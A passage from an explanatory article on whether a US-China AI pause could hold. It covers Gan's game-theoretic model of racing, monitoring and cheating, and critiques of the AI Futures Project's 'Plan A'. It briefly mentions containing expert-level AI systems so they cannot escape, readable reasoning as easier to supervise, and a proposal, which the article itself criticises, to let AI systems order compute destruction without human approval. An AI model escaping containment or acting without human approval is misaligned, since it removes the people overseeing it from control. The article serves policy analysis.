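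where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9 and δ is 13.2 percent, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. But Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion. The 12 months is therefore an assumption, not a measurement of how long an American pause could last.

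The form of restraint matters too. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the chance falls to 29 percent. If the leader instead slows down whenever the monthly risk gets too high, the chance rises to 97 percent. This is because it slows most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up.

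These figures assume that the danger ends once one country finishes. If the follower continues after that, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with the 12-month pause, compared with 99 percent in a race. An American pause would then do little good unless China also became more careful.

### What can companies do alone?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

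The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is small compared with even a three-month lead, so the delay hardly helps China, and it gives the rest of the world very little extra time. A company that stops alone faces closer competition from OpenAI and Google than from Moonshot.

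Many employees of AI companies seem to want a way for the companies to slow down together. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development, and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Chinese observers have been less trusting. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called in June for a pause.

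### Two versions of the race

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that rival states are unlikely to join an institution that requires them to share data and perhaps give up an advantage. Whether that is right depends on what each state expects to gain by racing.

In Gan's numerical example, each country gets 1 point for surviving. Strategic control of AI is worth another 4 points, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both race. A country loses 0.8 points for racing and 0.2 for pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. A country that races alone therefore has an 80 percent chance of getting all 5 points, which gives it an expected score of 4, or 3.2 after subtracting the 0.8 points for racing.

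In the second column of payoffs below, the only change is that the chance of catastrophe when just one country races rises from 20 to 40 percent.

| What happens | Payoff if racing alone is 20% risky | Payoff if racing alone is 40% risky |
|---|---|---|
| We race, they pause | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| We pause, they race | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At 20 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if neither raced.

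At 40 percent the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone. Each country now prefers joint restraint to winning, but still races if it can't rely on the other to hold back. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too.

The countries' incentives change when the risk from racing alone exceeds 34 percent. If the risk were above 70 percent regardless of how many countries raced, a country would do better to pause even if its rival kept racing.

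How hard an agreement is to keep therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is. In a stag hunt they mainly need reassurance that the other will comply, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a reason not to cheat once reassured. Trump has talked mostly about preserving the American lead, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. Xi's warnings about losing control could fit either game. If the two governments disagreed about the risk, the one that worried less would be more tempted to cheat, so the agreement would need enough monitoring to deter that government.

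### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan starts from the prisoner's dilemma and asks whether monitoring could make cheating unprofitable. If both countries stop building more capable models but continue safety research and keep installing chips, the follower stays nominally six months behind but gains computing power it could use to cheat.

In the example, compute doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day, and its research is four times as fast. It needs less time to overtake the leader's frozen models, so the leader has less time to discover the breakout and restart.

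| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race.

The exact turning point comes from two conditions. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat that succeeds gets 3.2 and one that fails gets 1.0, while an honest country gets 2.5. Cheating stops paying when

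*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

The burden of monitoring also must not exceed the gain from cooperation. Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than a race, and monitoring takes 27 points multiplied by *m* from each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and cooperation then ends. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but the burden of monitoring would exceed the gain from cooperation.

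Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until at least month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. A leader that needed two months to restart its own programme could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

The two countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that both did it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Cooperating would then be worth more and cheating less tempting, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

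A stronger follower shortens all these times. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and at the start 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion. China has about a seventh of American compute. If it used that compute as well as American companies use theirs, it would fall between two of Gan's other cases, in which cooperation ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. Chip controls might therefore help an agreement last, even though they make Beijing less willing to sign one.

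None of these dates is a forecast. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the example, the level of monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance would need six times as much monitoring at the outset, more than three times what either country would pay for.

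Gan also counts the follower as successful once it passes the leader's frozen models. In the main example, the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, so a breakout would be decisive only if a temporary lead were worth having.

A more dangerous race doesn't necessarily help an agreement hold. When Gan used the 80 percent risk from the simulations, the leader preferred to keep waiting after a breakout rather than join such a deadly race. The follower would know this and could cheat without prompting the leader to restart. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation would end about four months later.

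### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on July 9, 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a pause. It is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, and is meant to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* proposes that the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and later pause training. Until the pause, companies could train models only in data centres open to the other country's auditors. During the pause, both countries would put huge numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on safety, inside data centres designed to keep those systems from escaping. Each government would regulate its own companies. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would accept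 because it shares American worries about AI and, being behind, would gain from an agreement that kept the two countries level.

They don't want the pause to last much longer, because they doubt that the deal would survive. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, the chance would rise to 75 percent within twenty years, which is a serious problem for the decades-long halt that MIRI is prepared to accept.

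The same co-author puts the risk from a secret project at around 20 percent. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan is expected to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. That is optimistic compared with the 15 percent that Epoch AI has located from public sources. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

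#### Does the plan pass Gan's test?

Growth in compute strains an agreement more than the passage of time does. Gan has an agreement failing after 18.9 months, by which time compute has grown about ninefold. Plan A's pause would last much longer, at five years, but would let compute grow more slowly in the late 2030s. Figures from the plan, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, imply growth of between threefold and thirtyfold over the five years, with a middle value of about tenfold. At that middle value, the plan would only narrowly fail on growth alone.

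China's growing strength is a bigger problem. According to Forethought, Plan A would cut the American share of world compute from 80 to 35 percent by 2040 and raise the Chinese share from 8 to 20 percent. China would then have more than half as much compute as the United States. If a follower of that size were still six months behind, Gan's formula would give a response window of only about two months once compute had grown tenfold. The plan would also make research public, which could close the six-month gap and shorten the window further.

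The agreement could still hold if monitoring cost less than about 30 percent of what Gan assumes. Gan's figure is very high, since monitoring uses up more than half the gain from cooperating on the first day. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. If he is even roughly right, the agreement is unlikely to end because of the expense of monitoring. Gan does not count the harm from secrets that inspectors might learn.

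#### What if the deal collapses?

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks Plan A could make a collapse much more dangerous because companies would spend the 2030s building enormous amounts of compute. He calculates from the plan's figures that compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI improving itself about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

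The fastest of these figures is hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take a week however many chips are available. But a collapse could take longer than a day and still be too fast for governments to respond.

The plan's co-author accepts that the extra compute is dangerous, but thinks it is safer than getting the same progress from better algorithms, which are harder to guard than a data centre and could leak to a secret project. Plentiful compute would also let developers use less efficient methods that are easier to supervise, such as models that reason in readable text.

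Under the plan, the two countries would destroy most of their new compute if the deal collapsed. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, each close to its rival's territory. Each country's chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the other. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, destroying the American data centres would also mean losing its own, along with chip factories and much of an economy that by then ran on AI. The American developers might already have copied their models elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence works by persuading each side not to strike, but this agreement depends on the victim being willing to strike. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction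 without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it's frightening and contradicts the principle of human control that both governments endorse.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, which is also a problem for MAIM. Either country might also use the power to destroy compute for other reasons. For example, China could trigger the destruction because the American economy depended more on chips.

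#### Who would settle disputes?

Another objection in the same critique is that the plan has no agreed way to decide what companies may do with their compute. The two governments would see more of each other's research, but would still settle disagreements by bargaining and threats. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even this arrangement was better than no deal. It is probably better than an uncontrolled race. But two governments that can each wreck the other's economy would want a procedure to follow before doing so, and a joint council in which each government has a veto could deadlock.

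The critique also questions whether China would see the need for such an intrusive deal, given how far ahead it is in batteries, robots and electricity generation. The author conceded that the argument that Beijing would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up in AI, or didn't think a gap of a few months could be fatal. Washington would then have more reason to want one. An agreement is easiest to imagine when both governments fear losing, and that shared fear might not last long if one of them pulled ahead.

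Good inspections wouldn't be enough to make an agreement hold. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but doesn't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change.

#### Could the two countries stop adding compute?

Davidson leans towards freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. A country that cheated would then have less compute to use, and the two countries could add more later if software proved too risky. In Gan's model, a verified freeze would also stop growth in compute from shrinking the response window. Davidson concedes that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and that gains from software may be harder to make safe.

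He also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. A freeze would avoid that by keeping the American advantage in compute, but Beijing would probably reject a freeze for that reason. Plan A narrows the gap to persuade China to sign.
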